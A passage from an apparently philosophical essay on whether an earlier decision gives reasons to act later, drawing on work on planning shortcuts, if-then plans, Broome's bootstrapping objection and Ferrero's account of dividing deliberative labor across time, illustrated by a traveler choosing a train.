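An agent can also reuse part of an earlier plan and work out only the rest. This can save a lot of thought because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. If the traveler's route to the station has ten junctions with two choices at each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes. If she already knows the best way through the first five junctions, she has only 2⁵ = 32 routes left to compare.

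*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes two shortcuts that people and other animals use. One is to store the value of an action instead of recalculating it at every decision. The other, called action chunking, is to treat a series of actions as a single unit. Simulations in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* show why chunking would help a planner with a poor memory. Some simulated agents tended to lose their place when planning a long series of actions. Planning in chunks gave them fewer decisions to keep track of, which could allow them to reach a goal they would otherwise have failed to reach.

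Stored solutions go wrong when circumstances have changed since the agent worked them out. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* distinguishes between chunks that run to the end whatever happens on the way and stored policies that check the agent's situation before each action. If a footpath on the traveler's usual route is closed, a chunk of this kind would take her to the barrier, while a stored policy might take her around it. A stored solution that still works can also be wrong for a new purpose. Her usual route may be the quickest way to the station but a bad choice on a day when she needs to stop at a pharmacy.

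People can reuse conclusions about what is true as well as about what to do. *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* uses a process called amortized inference in its model. This process starts from a belief the mind reached earlier in similar conditions, instead of a random one. Suppose the traveler remembers that the drive takes 30 minutes, and each look at the traffic news halves the gap between her estimate and the truth. If the drive now takes 32 minutes, one look brings her estimate within a minute of the right answer. If roadworks have raised it to 70, one look brings her estimate only to 50. She could get closer by looking again, but then she would save less effort.

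Most of this work explains how reuse could save computation, but not how often people rely on it. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* is more directly relevant because it examines how people break a task into parts. It concludes that the amount of computation required affects where they divide it. But having a stored value or a familiar route is different from having decided to act. The traveler may remember that the drive takes 30 minutes without having intended to drive.

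### If-then plans

The largest body of experiments on prior decisions is about implementation intentions, which are plans like "if X happens, I will do Y". Peter Gollwitzer, the psychologist who developed the idea, contrasts them with goal intentions, which specify only the result a person wants. According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), such plans "delegate control" over starting an action to a situation the person has chosen in advance. The plan is supposed to make the situation easier to notice and the action easier to start.

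In *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026) require an if-then plan to have a cue the person can perceive, an action she can take directly, and a clear link between them. This definition excludes many ordinary plans, including the traveler's decision to take the early train on Thursday. "If my alarm goes off on Thursday, I will get up and walk to the station" would be an if-then plan.

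Estimates of how much these plans help have fallen. Researchers usually express the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests found an average *d* of 0.65. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* reports that a 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer found an average of 0.36 across all outcomes and 0.27 for behavior. If results are normally distributed, a *d* of 0.27 means that the average person with a plan does better than about 61% of people without one. Correcting for bias lowered the overall average to 0.35 by one method and 0.15 by another.

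Newer reviews of particular groups and behaviors also find modest benefits. Melum and Martiny-Huenger pooled 12 comparisons with 2,399 adults and found that if-then plans raised self-reported fruit and vegetable intake by 0.29 portions a day. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* gives an average effect of 0.31, or 0.18 without some small studies with unusually large effects. Leaving out the studies with a high risk of bias instead raised the average to 0.52.

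How much planning helps depends heavily on the task and the people. The Behavioral Scientist describes a study by Sheeran and Orbell in which 92% of women who planned how to make an appointment for cervical screening attended within three months, compared with 69% of the others. All 114 women had returned a questionnaire, and both groups were already highly motivated. In a trial by Nickerson and Rogers with 287,228 registered voters, turnout was 43.8% among those assigned to receive a call that prompted them to plan their vote and 42.9% among those assigned no call, though the callers did not reach many people in the first group.

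These are all measures of follow-through, which is different from saved deliberation. A woman who doesn't attend screening may have forgotten to make an appointment, or may have put it off without ever reconsidering whether to go. In either case, a plan that gets her to attend improves her follow-through without saving any deliberation. A plan could also save the traveler a good deal of thought without affecting her follow-through, if she would have boarded the train anyway. Some if-then plans even call for more thought, such as "if I get an alert about the line, I will compare the train with the car". To find out whether a plan saved deliberation, researchers would have to measure what people considered when it was time to act, or how long they took to start. Some of the benefit may also come from resisting temptation.

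### People and a planner that thinks for free

Cheng and colleagues ask whether the persistence they found is a flaw or an advantage. Their planner can't settle this because its score leaves out the effort of working out the best route. Since that takes effort for a person, they might do well to depart from the best route. The value of computation depends on how often another look at the map would help.

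A rough calculation from their results suggests that reconsidering after a drift would seldom have helped. The 50 students had about 450 random drifts in the first nine rounds, and only 14 drifts (about 3%) left the first restaurant farther away than the other. If the longer route took two extra steps each time, students who never reconsidered would have lost an average of only about 0.06 of a step per drift. In the tenth round, every student faced the rare case in which ignoring a drift was a mistake, so a student with a sensible policy of ignoring drifts would have looked irrational.

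But nobody measured how much effort it took to look at the map again, or showed that the students were following such a policy. Without an independent measure of that effort, one could justify almost any amount of persistence by assuming that thinking is hard enough. *Building momentum* reports simulations in which a strategy that makes people persist too long with a goal loses little when the goal's prospects change gradually. After a sudden change, the momentum would still favor the old goal. If a student noticed that the other restaurant was now closer and went to the first one anyway, saving thought can't justify her choice, because she had already made the comparison.

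## Does having decided change what one ought to do?

A student in Cheng and colleagues' grid experiment who knowingly took the longer route couldn't defend her choice by saying it saved her thinking, but she could say that she had already decided on the first restaurant. This would be a good defense if deciding to do something were itself a reason to do it.

The idea that deciding to do something gives one a reason to do it has some appeal. Bruno Verbeek, in *On the Normativity of Intentions*, gives the example of someone who decides to phone a colleague the next day and then doesn't. Perhaps he already knew when he decided that the colleague was too ill to answer, or didn't make sure he would have a phone, or kept going over the pros and cons. In each case he has made some kind of mistake, and the simplest explanation is that he gave himself a reason to call and then ignored it. In *How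 Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, Mintoff (2002) uses the name "commitment accounts" for theories on which an intention, together with beliefs about how to carry it out, is a complete reason for acting, without needing support from the agent's desires and preferences.

### The bootstrapping argument

John Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, argues that intentions are not reasons. His argument has five steps:

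1. You have no reason to do a certain thing and no reason not to.
2. You happen to decide to do it, so you now intend to do it.
3. If intentions are reasons, you now have a reason to do it.
4. You still have no reason not to do it, so the balance of your reasons favors doing it.
5. You therefore ought to do it.

Broome denies that intentions are reasons because he finds it implausible that just deciding to do something could make it true that you ought to do it. He calls this the bootstrapping objection and credits it to Bratman, who raised it in 1987.

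Verbeek suggests that wicked plans show the problem with treating intentions as reasons better than harmless ones do. A man who decides to poison his rich uncle for the inheritance should reconsider at once and abandon the plan. But if intentions are reasons, his decision gives him a reason to kill his uncle, a reason to buy poison, and a reason not to reconsider unless he learns something new.

Suppose we could put numbers on the traveler's reasons. On Thursday her reasons for taking the train add up to 10 and her reasons for taking the car add up to 12, so she ought to drive. If having decided on the train adds 3, the train's total rises to 13 and she ought to take it, although nothing about either journey has changed. A smaller weight would make these reversals rarer, but they would still happen when the options were close. Any weight at all would also count some of her reasons twice,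 because she reached her decision by weighing many of the reasons already included in the 10. And a small weight wouldn't explain why she normally boards without considering the car. As Ferrero summarizes Bratman's objections, a decision that worked as one more ordinary reason would be too weak in one way and too strong in another.

Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny draw a more radical conclusion, which Bratman calls the myth theory. On Verbeek's account of it, an intention is merely a report of the reasons an agent has found, much like Davidson's interim report, and people mistake the report for a further reason. This avoids bootstrapping, but it does little to explain why the traveler should treat the question as closed on Thursday. Other philosophers have tried to give decisions more influence than this without implying that deciding on a foolish act can make it reasonable.

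### Sunk preparations and reputation

Some effects of a decision may give the agent reasons by the time she acts. Ferrero calls theories that rely on such effects strategic accounts. In some of them, the agent carries out her decision so that she doesn't undo the preparations she has made. In others, she does so to preserve her reputation for steadfastness, including her reputation with herself.

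Suppose the traveler's train ticket costs $50, and driving would cost $30 in fuel. On Monday, driving is $20 cheaper. Once she has bought a nonrefundable ticket, taking the train will cost her nothing more, so it is now $30 cheaper than driving. This gives her a better case for the train even if buying the ticket was a mistake. She has lost the $50 whatever she does, so it is not a reason to take the train. If a colleague offers her a free lift, neither option will cost her anything more, and having paid for the ticket is no reason to refuse.

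The $30 she would save is a good reason, and she didn't create it out of nothing, because buying the ticket changed what each option would cost her. But the reason comes from the ticket, and she would have it even if her employer had bought the ticket without asking her. If she had chosen a train that didn't require a ticket in advance, she would not have this reason, but she could still act on her decision in the same way.

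The traveler may also board the train to protect her reputation with herself, since breaking her decision would make it harder to trust her own decisions in future. Ferrero objects that this is a technique for managing a later self who is reluctant or irrational, and that it resembles precommitment more than an ordinary decision. It gives her a reason to take the train that has nothing to do with the merits of the trip. To be of any use, that reason has to be strong enough to overcome her resistance, and it will be just as strong if she is right to resist, for example because she realizes on Thursday that the car would be better. She can set an ordinary decision aside when she no longer agrees with it, but she would have to outweigh or remove an incentive like this one. If she boards because of the incentive, she acts, in Ferrero's terms, "as a result" of her decision and not "out of" it.

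The traveler bought her ticket because she needed one, so "manipulation" is too strong a word for the purchase. The word fits reputation better, but a reputation for steadfastness is useful largely because one's decisions are usually worth keeping, so it can't fully explain why they are worth keeping. Strategic accounts correctly identify some reasons that people have after making decisions, but those reasons come from what the decision led to. A traveler who has made no preparations and doesn't care about her reputation can still get on the train because she decided to.

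### Choosing between equal options

Selection accounts rely on cases where the agent's other reasons don't settle what to do. If two options are equally good, she has to pick one, and on these accounts her decision gives her a new reason to do what she picked. Broome's argument applies here too, because in his example nothing counts either way before the decision. A defender could reply that the result is harmless, because the new reason only breaks a tie and so can't make a worse option come out ahead of a better one.

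Ferrero agrees that a selection doesn't manipulate anyone, but doubts that it binds anyone. He imagines driving to a party by one of two equally good routes and giving a friend a lift. The friend doesn't mind which route he takes but needs to know in advance where to wait. Suppose he tells himself that he will take route A. He can then forget this, or change his mind several times, and tell his friend to wait on route B, without making a mistake. After that, it would be irrational for him to take route A, but only because his friend will be waiting on route B. Likewise, if he is already driving along one of the routes, his reason to stay on it is that it is too late or too much trouble to turn back.

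Ferrero concludes that the traveler breaks the tie only when he first takes a step that suits just one route, such as making the call or turning at the junction. Until then, his selection gives him no reason to stick to it. Afterward, the step gives him all the reason he needs to continue on the route it suits, and it would do so even if he had originally selected the other one.

When there is nothing to coordinate, the traveler does nothing wrong if she decides on Monday to sit on the left side of the train and on Thursday sits on the right. Her earlier choice may incline her toward the left, and she may be happy to follow it, but rationality doesn't require her to. Ferrero adds that someone who always forgot such choices wouldn't be irrational. She would be in trouble only if she couldn't pick when the time came, like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay.

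Her earlier thinking can still help, because finding out that two options are equally good may take a lot of work. On Thursday she can rely on Monday's conclusion that it doesn't matter where she sits and pick a side without comparing them again. If she finds that the left side is in full sun, that conclusion no longer holds and her choice of the left becomes irrelevant.

Verbeek's example of a long project is harder for Ferrero's argument. Someone can't say whether learning the piano or studying philosophy would be more worthwhile, and picks the piano. She now seems to have a reason to practice every day, which she wouldn't have if she had picked philosophy. Raz answers that there was already a conditional reason, roughly that anyone who has taken up the piano should practice, and that her decision only makes it apply to her. Raz also denies that there is a general reason to take the means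 to whatever one intends, so the man with the rich uncle doesn't acquire a reason to buy poison.

Ferrero's treatment of the party suggests another answer. Before her first lesson, the piano student could switch to philosophy without making a mistake. After two years, what she has learned gives her a reason to continue. In between, an hour of practice is worthwhile only if she is likely to keep going, and her intention matters partly because it makes that likely. If so, her intention is evidence about her future conduct, which affects the value of practicing today. Verbeek thinks that people often create reasons by forming intentions, and that the bootstrapping objection is less damaging than most writers suppose. He calls his version of this position the authority view. The piano example makes it hard to deny that intentions can affect what one should do, but it doesn't show that they do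 so in the way ordinary reasons do.

Even a successful selection account would leave out most decisions. The traveler, for example, chose the train on Monday because she thought it was better than the car, so she had no tie to break.

### Acting on an intention or giving it up

Broome uses what he calls a normative requirement to explain what is wrong with someone who intends to do something and doesn't do it. Ferrero illustrates this kind of requirement with belief. Suppose that *q* obviously follows from *p*. Someone who believes *p* but not *q* is not as she ought to be. But believing *p* does not by itself give her a reason to believe *q*, since *p* may be false. She can resolve the conflict either by believing *q* or by ceasing to believe *p*.

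For intentions, the difference depends on how much the word "ought" covers:

- If you intend to do something, then you ought to do it.
- You ought to be such that, if you intend to do something, you do it.

On the first reading, the man who intends to poison his uncle ought to do so. The second reading doesn't imply this, because he can also meet the requirement by giving up his intention, and the requirement doesn't favor either way of meeting it. The second reading therefore avoids bootstrapping and still explains why the person who intends to make a phone call and doesn't make it has gone wrong. In the 3:AM interview *Weighing Goods and People, Ethics out of Economics, Rationality through Reasoning*, Broome compares the role of intentions in rationality to that of contracts in law. Rationality requires people who intend an end to intend what they believe is a necessary means to it, just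 as the law requires people who have made a contract to fulfill it.

Ferrero is willing to accept the requirement when someone decides to do something right now and doesn't do it. The requirement is harder to accept when time passes between the decision and the action, because people can change their minds in the meantime without being irrational. Broome allows for this by holding that a person has to carry out an earlier decision only if she hasn't repudiated it, and that repudiating it isn't irrational.

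On this view, the traveler could stand on the platform on Thursday, think "never mind", and walk away. She would have met the requirement without learning anything new or finding a fault in Monday's decision. The requirement rules out very little beyond letting the train leave while she still intends to be on it. If she may always cancel her decision for no reason, it is hard to see how that decision binds her.

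Broome replies that an agent doesn't repudiate an intention just by ceasing to have it. She must deliberately distance herself from it, with at least a moment's thought. This makes repudiation a little harder, but it doesn't explain why she should need to repudiate the intention at all. Ferrero complains that calling a decision's hold on the agent a normative requirement only restates that the decision stands by default, which is what needed explaining.

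Broome further explains that people usually keep their intentions until they carry them out, that they could never complete anything that takes time without this tendency, and that it is rational to have it. Ferrero accepts that the tendency is useful but thinks the explanation makes a decision the start of a process that then continues by itself. The traveler would be using her reason on Thursday only if she interrupted that process, and not if she simply boarded.

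On another reading, the traveler does exercise reason when she boards. She notices that not boarding would be inconsistent with her decision, and she boards to avoid the inconsistency. But it is unclear why choosing one thing on Monday and another on Thursday is inconsistent. Carrying out an intention and giving it up are also equally good ways to meet a requirement of consistency, whereas people normally treat a decision as something to carry out unless there is a reason not to.

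One could narrow the permission to repudiate. Some of Broome's remarks suggest that a person may freely drop an intention because she formed it for no particular reason. The traveler had reasons for choosing the train, so this permission wouldn't apply to her. But then her original reasons seem to be what gives the decision its force, and a defender of the requirement would need to explain why they still matter on Thursday, when she isn't thinking about them.

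### Does the past matter at all?

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss are the best-known defenders of time-slice rationality, the view that what is rational for an agent now depends only on her present mental states. If they are right, the traveler's decision on Monday does not by itself affect what is rational for her on Thursday. It matters only through what she then remembers or believes about it, much as a decision by someone else with the same information and aims would.

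Cases of bad memory support this view. If the traveler has completely forgotten her decision to take the train, it isn't irrational for her to compare the options again. If she falsely remembers choosing the train, boarding is as reasonable as it would be if the memory were accurate. In both cases, what she should do seems to depend on what she remembers now, not on what happened on Monday.

The view can also explain why most people's plans are fairly stable. Ferrero (2014), in *Diachronic Structural Rationality*, points out that a person could be required at each moment to intend whatever she then thinks she has most reason to do. If she keeps thinking the train is best, she will keep intending to take it, without any separate requirement to stick to her earlier intention.

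It is hard to state a requirement that does more than this, as Ferrero (2012) shows in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*. Suppose the rule is that if you intended on Monday to take the train on Thursday, you must still intend to take it on Thursday. The rule would apply even if you had since realized that taking the train was a terrible idea, so it allows bootstrapping. Suppose we add that the rule applies only if you still believe you have adequate grounds for taking the train. Then that belief is enough to make your intention rational, and it doesn't matter what you intended on Monday.

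Bratman has proposed a requirement that might avoid both problems. He holds that it is irrational to abandon an intention at the time of action if you have been confident throughout that your grounds adequately support it. This makes a difference when two options are equally good. If the traveler has picked the 6:00 train over an equally good 6:10, her present reasons don't favor the 6:00. If she must still take it, her decision on Monday affects what she is rationally required to do on Thursday.

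Ferrero thinks a person who has decided to take one train needn't stick with that decision. If switching trains leaves her with a plan that is just as good, he sees no reason to call her irrational. Repeated switching would waste time and effort, but that only supports a general policy against it and doesn't make each switch a mistake. Bratman worries that a person who switches plans like this will lose control over her own life. Ferrero replies that this could happen if she switched often, but not from a single harmless change.

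In the earlier example of the corridor with two equally good exits, the agent's first step made one exit better than the other, so only a planner too imprecise to notice the difference needed its earlier choice to stay on course. This supports Ferrero's view over Bratman's.

### Replies to the time-slice view

Abelard Podgorski has defended requirements that hold across time. He points out that we criticize people for how they form, reconsider and update their attitudes, as well as for the attitudes they have at any one moment. Suppose the traveler compares the train with the car for the fifth time on Wednesday evening. Her beliefs and intentions may not conflict at any moment, yet she seems to be thinking badly. A defender of the time-slice view could answer that if she remembers the first four comparisons, those memories give her good reason not to start a fifth, and that if she doesn't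 remember them, she has been unlucky. This answer handles the example fairly well, but it shifts attention from the repetition, which seemed to be the mistake, to a single decision to begin again.

Ferrero makes the related point that rational requirements apply only to someone who lasts long enough to meet them. Someone who existed only for an instant could have inconsistent beliefs but couldn't correct them, because that takes time. He admits that this doesn't show much, since a person could make every correction promptly and still have beliefs and plans that changed from one minute to the next.

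Ferrero therefore defends one stronger requirement, on attitudes that a person has kept from the past. She may reject such an attitude if she suspects that her memory is faulty, or that she lacked information or competence when she formed it, but rejecting it without any such suspicion would be irrational. His example is a mathematician who can take only a few steps of a proof at a time. If she threw out her earlier results arbitrarily, she would have to start from scratch every day and would make no progress. Ferrero distinguishes this from forgetting a result, quoting Timothy Williamson's remark that "forgetting is not irrational; it is just unfortunate".

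Ferrero considers this requirement irreducible because it applies to attitudes specifically as things the person has retained. But he argues that it needn't connect two stages of the same person's life. If a series of mathematicians each existed for a moment and received the previous one's results as if remembering them, each would be irrational to reject those results arbitrarily, and together they could prove a long theorem. The requirement therefore protects what comes from the past, whether or not that past is the person's own.

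The requirement is also weaker for intentions than for beliefs. The mathematicians are all trying to find out what is true, so one can use another's results. What a person should do depends partly on what she cares about, which can change. She may also object to letting an earlier self control her just because it came first. Ferrero therefore thinks she should rely on a retained intention only if she can endorse it from her present point of view. This conclusion is much weaker than he had hoped for. The case for keeping plans stable over long periods depends mostly on the benefits, which he thinks are substantial for nearly everyone but vary with circumstances.

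A defender of the time-slice view could try to explain even this limited requirement in terms of the traveler's present attitudes. If she remembers deciding, has no doubts about her memory or her judgment on Monday, and drops the decision anyway, those attitudes seem to fit together badly. In his 2012 paper, Ferrero accepts something similar about a rule of his own. The rule applies to an agent who takes her capacity for deliberation to be limited, has an intention from an earlier time, trusts her memory of it, and believes that it is still justified. She must keep the intention unless she adopts another that she considers equally well supported. This avoids bootstrapping, because the rule no longer requires her to keep the intention if she stops believing that it is justified. The intention still makes a difference, because she can hold that belief without examining the grounds again. She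 needs only to believe that she is in no better position to decide than before.

But all four conditions describe her state of mind on Thursday, and Ferrero concedes that the rule is, strictly speaking, about attitudes she has at one time. Both sides can therefore say that the traveler should keep her intention when she remembers it and has no reason to doubt it. They disagree only about whether rationality ever demands this because of the past itself, and the cases of forgetting and false memory suggest that it usually doesn't.

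### A decision as information

Suppose the traveler remembers choosing the train but not why. If her Monday-evening choices about travel are right nine times out of ten, and she has no other evidence, she should be about 90% confident that the train is better. Her memory changes what she should believe about the two journeys, but it doesn't make the train faster or cheaper.

This gives a way to tell evidence apart from an additional reason. Suppose she finds out on Wednesday that she misread the timetable. If her decision to take the train was an additional reason that added 3 to the case for taking it, it would still add 3, because she did make that decision. If the decision was only evidence, it now counts for little or nothing. The second description seems clearly right. It also explains why the man with the rich uncle gains no reason to kill him by planning to. He can see that the plan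 is terrible, so having settled on it doesn't count in its favor.

Ferrero reports Mintoff's objection that this kind of account can't explain how a decision makes an action rational when the options are equally good. Picking the 6:00 train is certainly no evidence that it is better than the 6:10. But if Ferrero is right about the routes to the party, merely picking an option doesn't give anyone a reason to stick with it, so the account has nothing to explain in such cases.

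A harder problem is that people normally weigh a piece of evidence together with whatever else they know. On Thursday the traveler may know a lot about the weather, the roads and how tired she is, but she boards the train without weighing any of it.

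## Why may a later self accept an earlier decision without checking it?

The traveler may have a good reason not to weigh the weather and the roads again on Thursday, since she already did so on Monday. To avoid counting them twice, she can either reconsider the forecast, the fares and everything else from scratch, or rely on her decision and leave them out. If she relies on the decision, it replaces her other reasons instead of being added to them. In the 1970s, Joseph Raz described reasons that work this way.

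### Reasons for leaving out other reasons

Raz used the term "exclusionary reason" for a reason to disregard certain other reasons. The reasons it excludes are first-order reasons, which are ordinary considerations for or against doing something, such as the fare or the weather. An exclusionary reason is second-order because it is about how to treat first-order reasons. It doesn't outweigh them or show that they are weak. For example, a judge may have to disregard a confession because the police obtained it illegally, however convincing she finds it.

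Ferrero's 2010 paper builds on Raz's idea of a protected reason, which combines a first-order reason to do something with an exclusionary reason to disregard some of the other reasons that bear on doing it. Ferrero calls a protected reason maximally protected if it excludes all of those other reasons. When the traveler's reasons added up to 10 for the train and 12 for the car, an ordinary reason from her decision could change the outcome only if it had enough weight. If the decision gives her a maximally protected reason, she doesn't consider either total on Thursday, so the weight of that reason doesn't matter.

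Commands have the same structure as decisions, which may be why some philosophers describe decisions as commands that people give themselves. Ferrero thinks the comparison is misleading. A legitimate authority can bind someone to do what she would never have chosen for herself, but a decision has no such independent claim on the person who made it. If it did, a man who has decided to poison his uncle could say that his decision excludes every reason against poisoning him. So the structure of a protected reason isn't enough to justify acting on a decision. We also need to know when the reason is valid. Raz mentioned several possible grounds for its validity, including what the decision is evidence of, and Ferrero argues that this ground gives decisions their authority over time.

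### Dividing the work of deliberation

On Ferrero's account, the traveler works out on Monday what to do on Thursday. On Thursday she treats her memory of the decision, or a note in her diary, as a stand-in for the conclusion she would reach if she deliberated again, so she can act on the decision without rechecking it. Ferrero calls this a division of deliberative labor between her earlier and later selves.

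The decision itself gives the traveler no further reason to take the train. If someone asks why she is taking it, she can refer to whatever reasons she had on Monday, even if she can no longer list them. Ferrero calls the decision "transparent" because her original assessment of the trip is still what justifies her action. This lets his account avoid bootstrapping, since someone who can see that her plan is terrible can't treat her decision as a substitute for the judgment she would make now.

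The traveler can lose this reason without finding a stronger one. If she learns that she misread the timetable, she has grounds to doubt the decision, so she can set it aside, and all the reasons it excluded count again.

But the same fact can be both an excluded reason and a ground for doubt. A delay on the line is a reason not to take the train, and the traveler is supposed to disregard such reasons, but the delay also suggests that Monday's decision is out of date. She therefore can't ignore every fact about the trip, but she can avoid weighing these facts against each other unless one of them makes her doubt the decision.

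### Would she agree now?

She could decide whether to rely on the decision by asking whether she would reach the same verdict now, but this test goes wrong when she is in a worse position to deliberate than she was before. It works well if she is as alert and well informed on Thursday as she was on Monday. If she is better informed, it gives her a reason to think again, which also seems right.

Suppose that one of the two options is better, and that the traveler identifies it nine times out of ten on Monday evening but only six times out of ten when she is half asleep on Thursday. If her mistakes on the two occasions are unrelated, her verdicts will agree with probability

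(0.9 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.58.

A sleepy agent has reason to rely on the decision she made on Monday, because it has a 90% chance of being right and a new one would have only a 60% chance. This is true even though she is only slightly more likely than not to reach the same decision again. The sleepier she is, the less likely she is to agree with Monday's decision, but she also has more reason to rely on it because her new decision would be less reliable.

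Ferrero therefore changes the test. The traveler should ask what she would now conclude about Thursday's trip, given what she cares about on Thursday, if she could deliberate under conditions as good as Monday's. With the same figures, the chance of agreement is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82, however tired she is.

She needs a decision that she made under good enough conditions and can't improve on now. She doesn't have to imagine perfect conditions. Someone with sensors on every road could probably choose better, but knowing this doesn't help her at the station.

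### The four conditions

Ferrero concludes that an earlier decision gives the later self a valid reason of this kind if and only if it meets four conditions:

- The earlier self had no disqualifying defect, such as irrationality or weakness of will.
- The conditions for deliberating have not improved since then.
- The earlier self judged from the later self's practical standpoint, which consists of her basic cares, concerns, values and preferences.
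- The later self can reasonably expect that she would reach the same verdict under conditions as good as the earlier ones and without any defect of rationality she may have now.

The traveler was calm and competent on Monday evening, so she meets the requirement about defects. She would not have met it if she had chosen the train in a rage over a parking fine. The train might still have been the right choice, but on Thursday she couldn't have treated her decision as evidence of that.

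She is normally in a worse position to deliberate on Thursday morning than on Monday, because she has less time and is less alert. But if the organizers postpone the meeting until the evening, she has a free morning, a clear head and a report on the actual traffic, which she could only guess at on Monday. She should then no longer rely on Monday's decision. Ferrero adds that an improvement matters only if it could affect the conclusion. If ice has closed the only road, for example, she has no reason to spend her free morning thinking about whether to drive.

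The standpoint condition concerns what she cares about. On Monday she chose the early train because she wanted to impress a client, and that normally matters just as much to her on Thursday. But if she decides on Wednesday to leave her job, and a night's sleep now matters more to her than the client's opinion, she is no longer trying to work out how best to impress the client, as she was on Monday. This is so even though her reasoning on Monday contained no mistake and she has no better information about the journey.

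It isn't always clear whether someone's standpoint has changed. When the alarm goes off on Thursday, the traveler may well care more about staying in bed than about the meeting. If her values have really changed, Monday's decision no longer reflects them. If she only feels this way because she is half asleep, this is exactly when she should rely on that decision. Ferrero says that the relevant standpoint is presumably one that an agent shares across time, not that of a single moment. This is a good reason to discount a preference that will be gone after breakfast. It helps less with a mood that lasts for months, which might be either a new outlook or a prolonged distortion of the old one.

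The traveler might meet the first three conditions and still not reasonably expect to reach the same verdict. Suppose she gets an alert on Thursday about trouble on the line. She decided competently on Monday, is still too sleepy to deliberate well, and still wants to impress the client. But she can't assume that someone thinking as clearly as she did on Monday would choose the train after seeing the alert. The alert also arguably improves her information, so these two conditions overlap.

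All the conditions are necessary, because a later self can correctly expect to agree with an earlier one even when both are wrong. If the traveler always forgets to include parking time, she could repeat Monday's deliberation twenty times and reach the same wrong verdict each time.

### When new considerations turn up

The traveler also left some things unchecked on Monday. She never looked up the roadworks, for example, because it was getting late and she thought she had done enough. If she remembers this on Thursday, does it undermine her decision?

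Ferrero thinks that an earlier decision often doesn't take everything relevant into account, because most people have to stop deliberating before they have considered it all. In deciding, they exclude whatever they haven't considered. This gives the decision a separate protection, which he calls an end-of-deliberation reason. It explains why someone should act as decided even though there may be unexamined considerations against doing so. The reason that comes from dividing deliberative labor explains why she should act as decided rather than deliberate again later. Someone who decides to leave a burning building right now needs the protection against unexamined considerations, but she has no earlier decision to rely on.

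The traveler chose not to look into the roadworks, so merely remembering them doesn't show that she stopped deliberating too soon. They would matter if she were now better placed overall to decide, for instance because she had plenty of time and a complete list of closures. Otherwise, she would be reopening the question because of a gap she had already accepted.

### What a perfect deliberator could do without

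Velleman suggested that a decision is effective only if it gets the later self to make a choice she wouldn't otherwise have made. Decisions as Ferrero describes them are supposed to match what she would choose without them, so they may seem to fail this test. Ferrero answers that they change how she arrives at her choice. When she is half asleep, they may also change what she does, but they don't make her do anything she would reject if she could think as clearly as she did on Monday.

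Ferrero concludes from this that agents with no limits on their thinking would not need future-directed decisions for the division of deliberative labor. These "frictionless deliberators", a phrase Ferrero borrows from Bratman, can deliberate instantly with full information and have a stable practical standpoint. A traveler like this could deliberate about Thursday's trip on Monday, on Wednesday and on the platform, and reach the same verdict each time without effort, so she would have no use for Monday's decision on Thursday.

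She could still plan. On Monday she could foresee that she would choose the early train on Thursday, so she could arrange the lunch and tell her colleague when to meet her. Ferrero thinks she would coordinate with her future conduct even better than we do. At each moment she would decide only what to do at that moment, relying on accurate expectations about what she would decide later. If two trains were equally good, telling her colleague which one to meet would settle which one she took, as the phone call settled the choice between the two routes to the party.

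Ferrero's perfect deliberator has to be perfect on both Monday and Thursday, and her values can't change in between. If she expected them to change, she couldn't count on reaching the same verdict on Thursday, however quickly she could think. A machine or person that merely deliberates very fast is therefore still far from able to do without decisions. For everyone else, a decision is useful because of a limitation, and relying on it is justified because it approximates what they would do without that limitation.

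### Errors that nobody notices

Suppose the traveler misread the timetable on Monday. Her decision was wrong, but nothing on Thursday gives her reason to doubt it, so she goes to the station and misses the meeting. Ferrero accepts that cases like this are inevitable when deliberative labor is divided. She could prevent them only by continually checking whether the train was still the best choice, or whether her decision and her memory of it were still reliable, and then she would save no effort.

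Ferrero separates two criticisms of someone who relies on an earlier decision. One is that she shouldn't have accepted it, for instance because she remembered being furious when she made it. The other is that the decision was incorrect. Only the second applies to a traveler who misreads a timetable on Monday and acts on the resulting plan on Thursday. She makes no mistake on Thursday, but by relying on Monday's work she takes responsibility for its faults.

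He is more worried about people who accept all their earlier decisions uncritically. They would act on bad decisions merely because they had made them, even though nothing in the account implies that this is justified. A rational agent therefore has to stay alert for at least the most obvious grounds for doubt. If someone properly challenges her, she should be able to explain why she trusts the decision or why the action is a good one, and not just say that she decided to do it.

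### Deciding for a distant self

The traveler decides for a self who is three days older and cares about much the same things. Morton (2013), in *Deliberating for Our Far Future Selves*, asks what gives someone the authority to deliberate for a self far in the future. She contrasts opening an umbrella at the first drops of rain with planning and writing a book.

According to Morton, the earlier self must be confident that her reasons support making the commitment and that the later self will see their force as she does. Morton calls this sharing a normative perspective. She holds that it takes more than being the same person or knowing what reasons the later self will have, and that it is possible only if the earlier self sees her reasons as having certain features.

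Suppose the traveler decides at 25 that at 50 she will give up her job and raise sheep, because she values solitude above almost everything. She may predict correctly how much land will cost and how strong her back will be. But if she values company more than solitude at 50, those correct predictions won't be enough for her to accept the decision as her own.

Ferrero's standpoint condition leads to the same verdict, but he states it mainly as a condition on what the later self may accept, while Morton asks whether the earlier self was warranted in deciding for the later one. These questions can have different answers. At 25 the traveler might have had every reason to think that her love of solitude would last, but if it didn't, she would still have good reason to abandon the plan at 50. Or she might have had no idea at 25 what she would care about at 50, and then turned out to care about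 the same things. In that case, her decision was rash, but at 50 it meets the standpoint condition.

Ferrero also says that the earlier self shouldn't leave a project to her later self unless she can expect that self to be rational and to agree with her assessment. Otherwise, she might want some form of precommitment. This expectation is easy to justify over three days but often hard over 25 years. Long-range decisions may therefore be more useful for settling what to do next than what to do at the end. For example, the traveler at 25 can reasonably decide to spend this summer on a farm.

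### Is there anything to explain?

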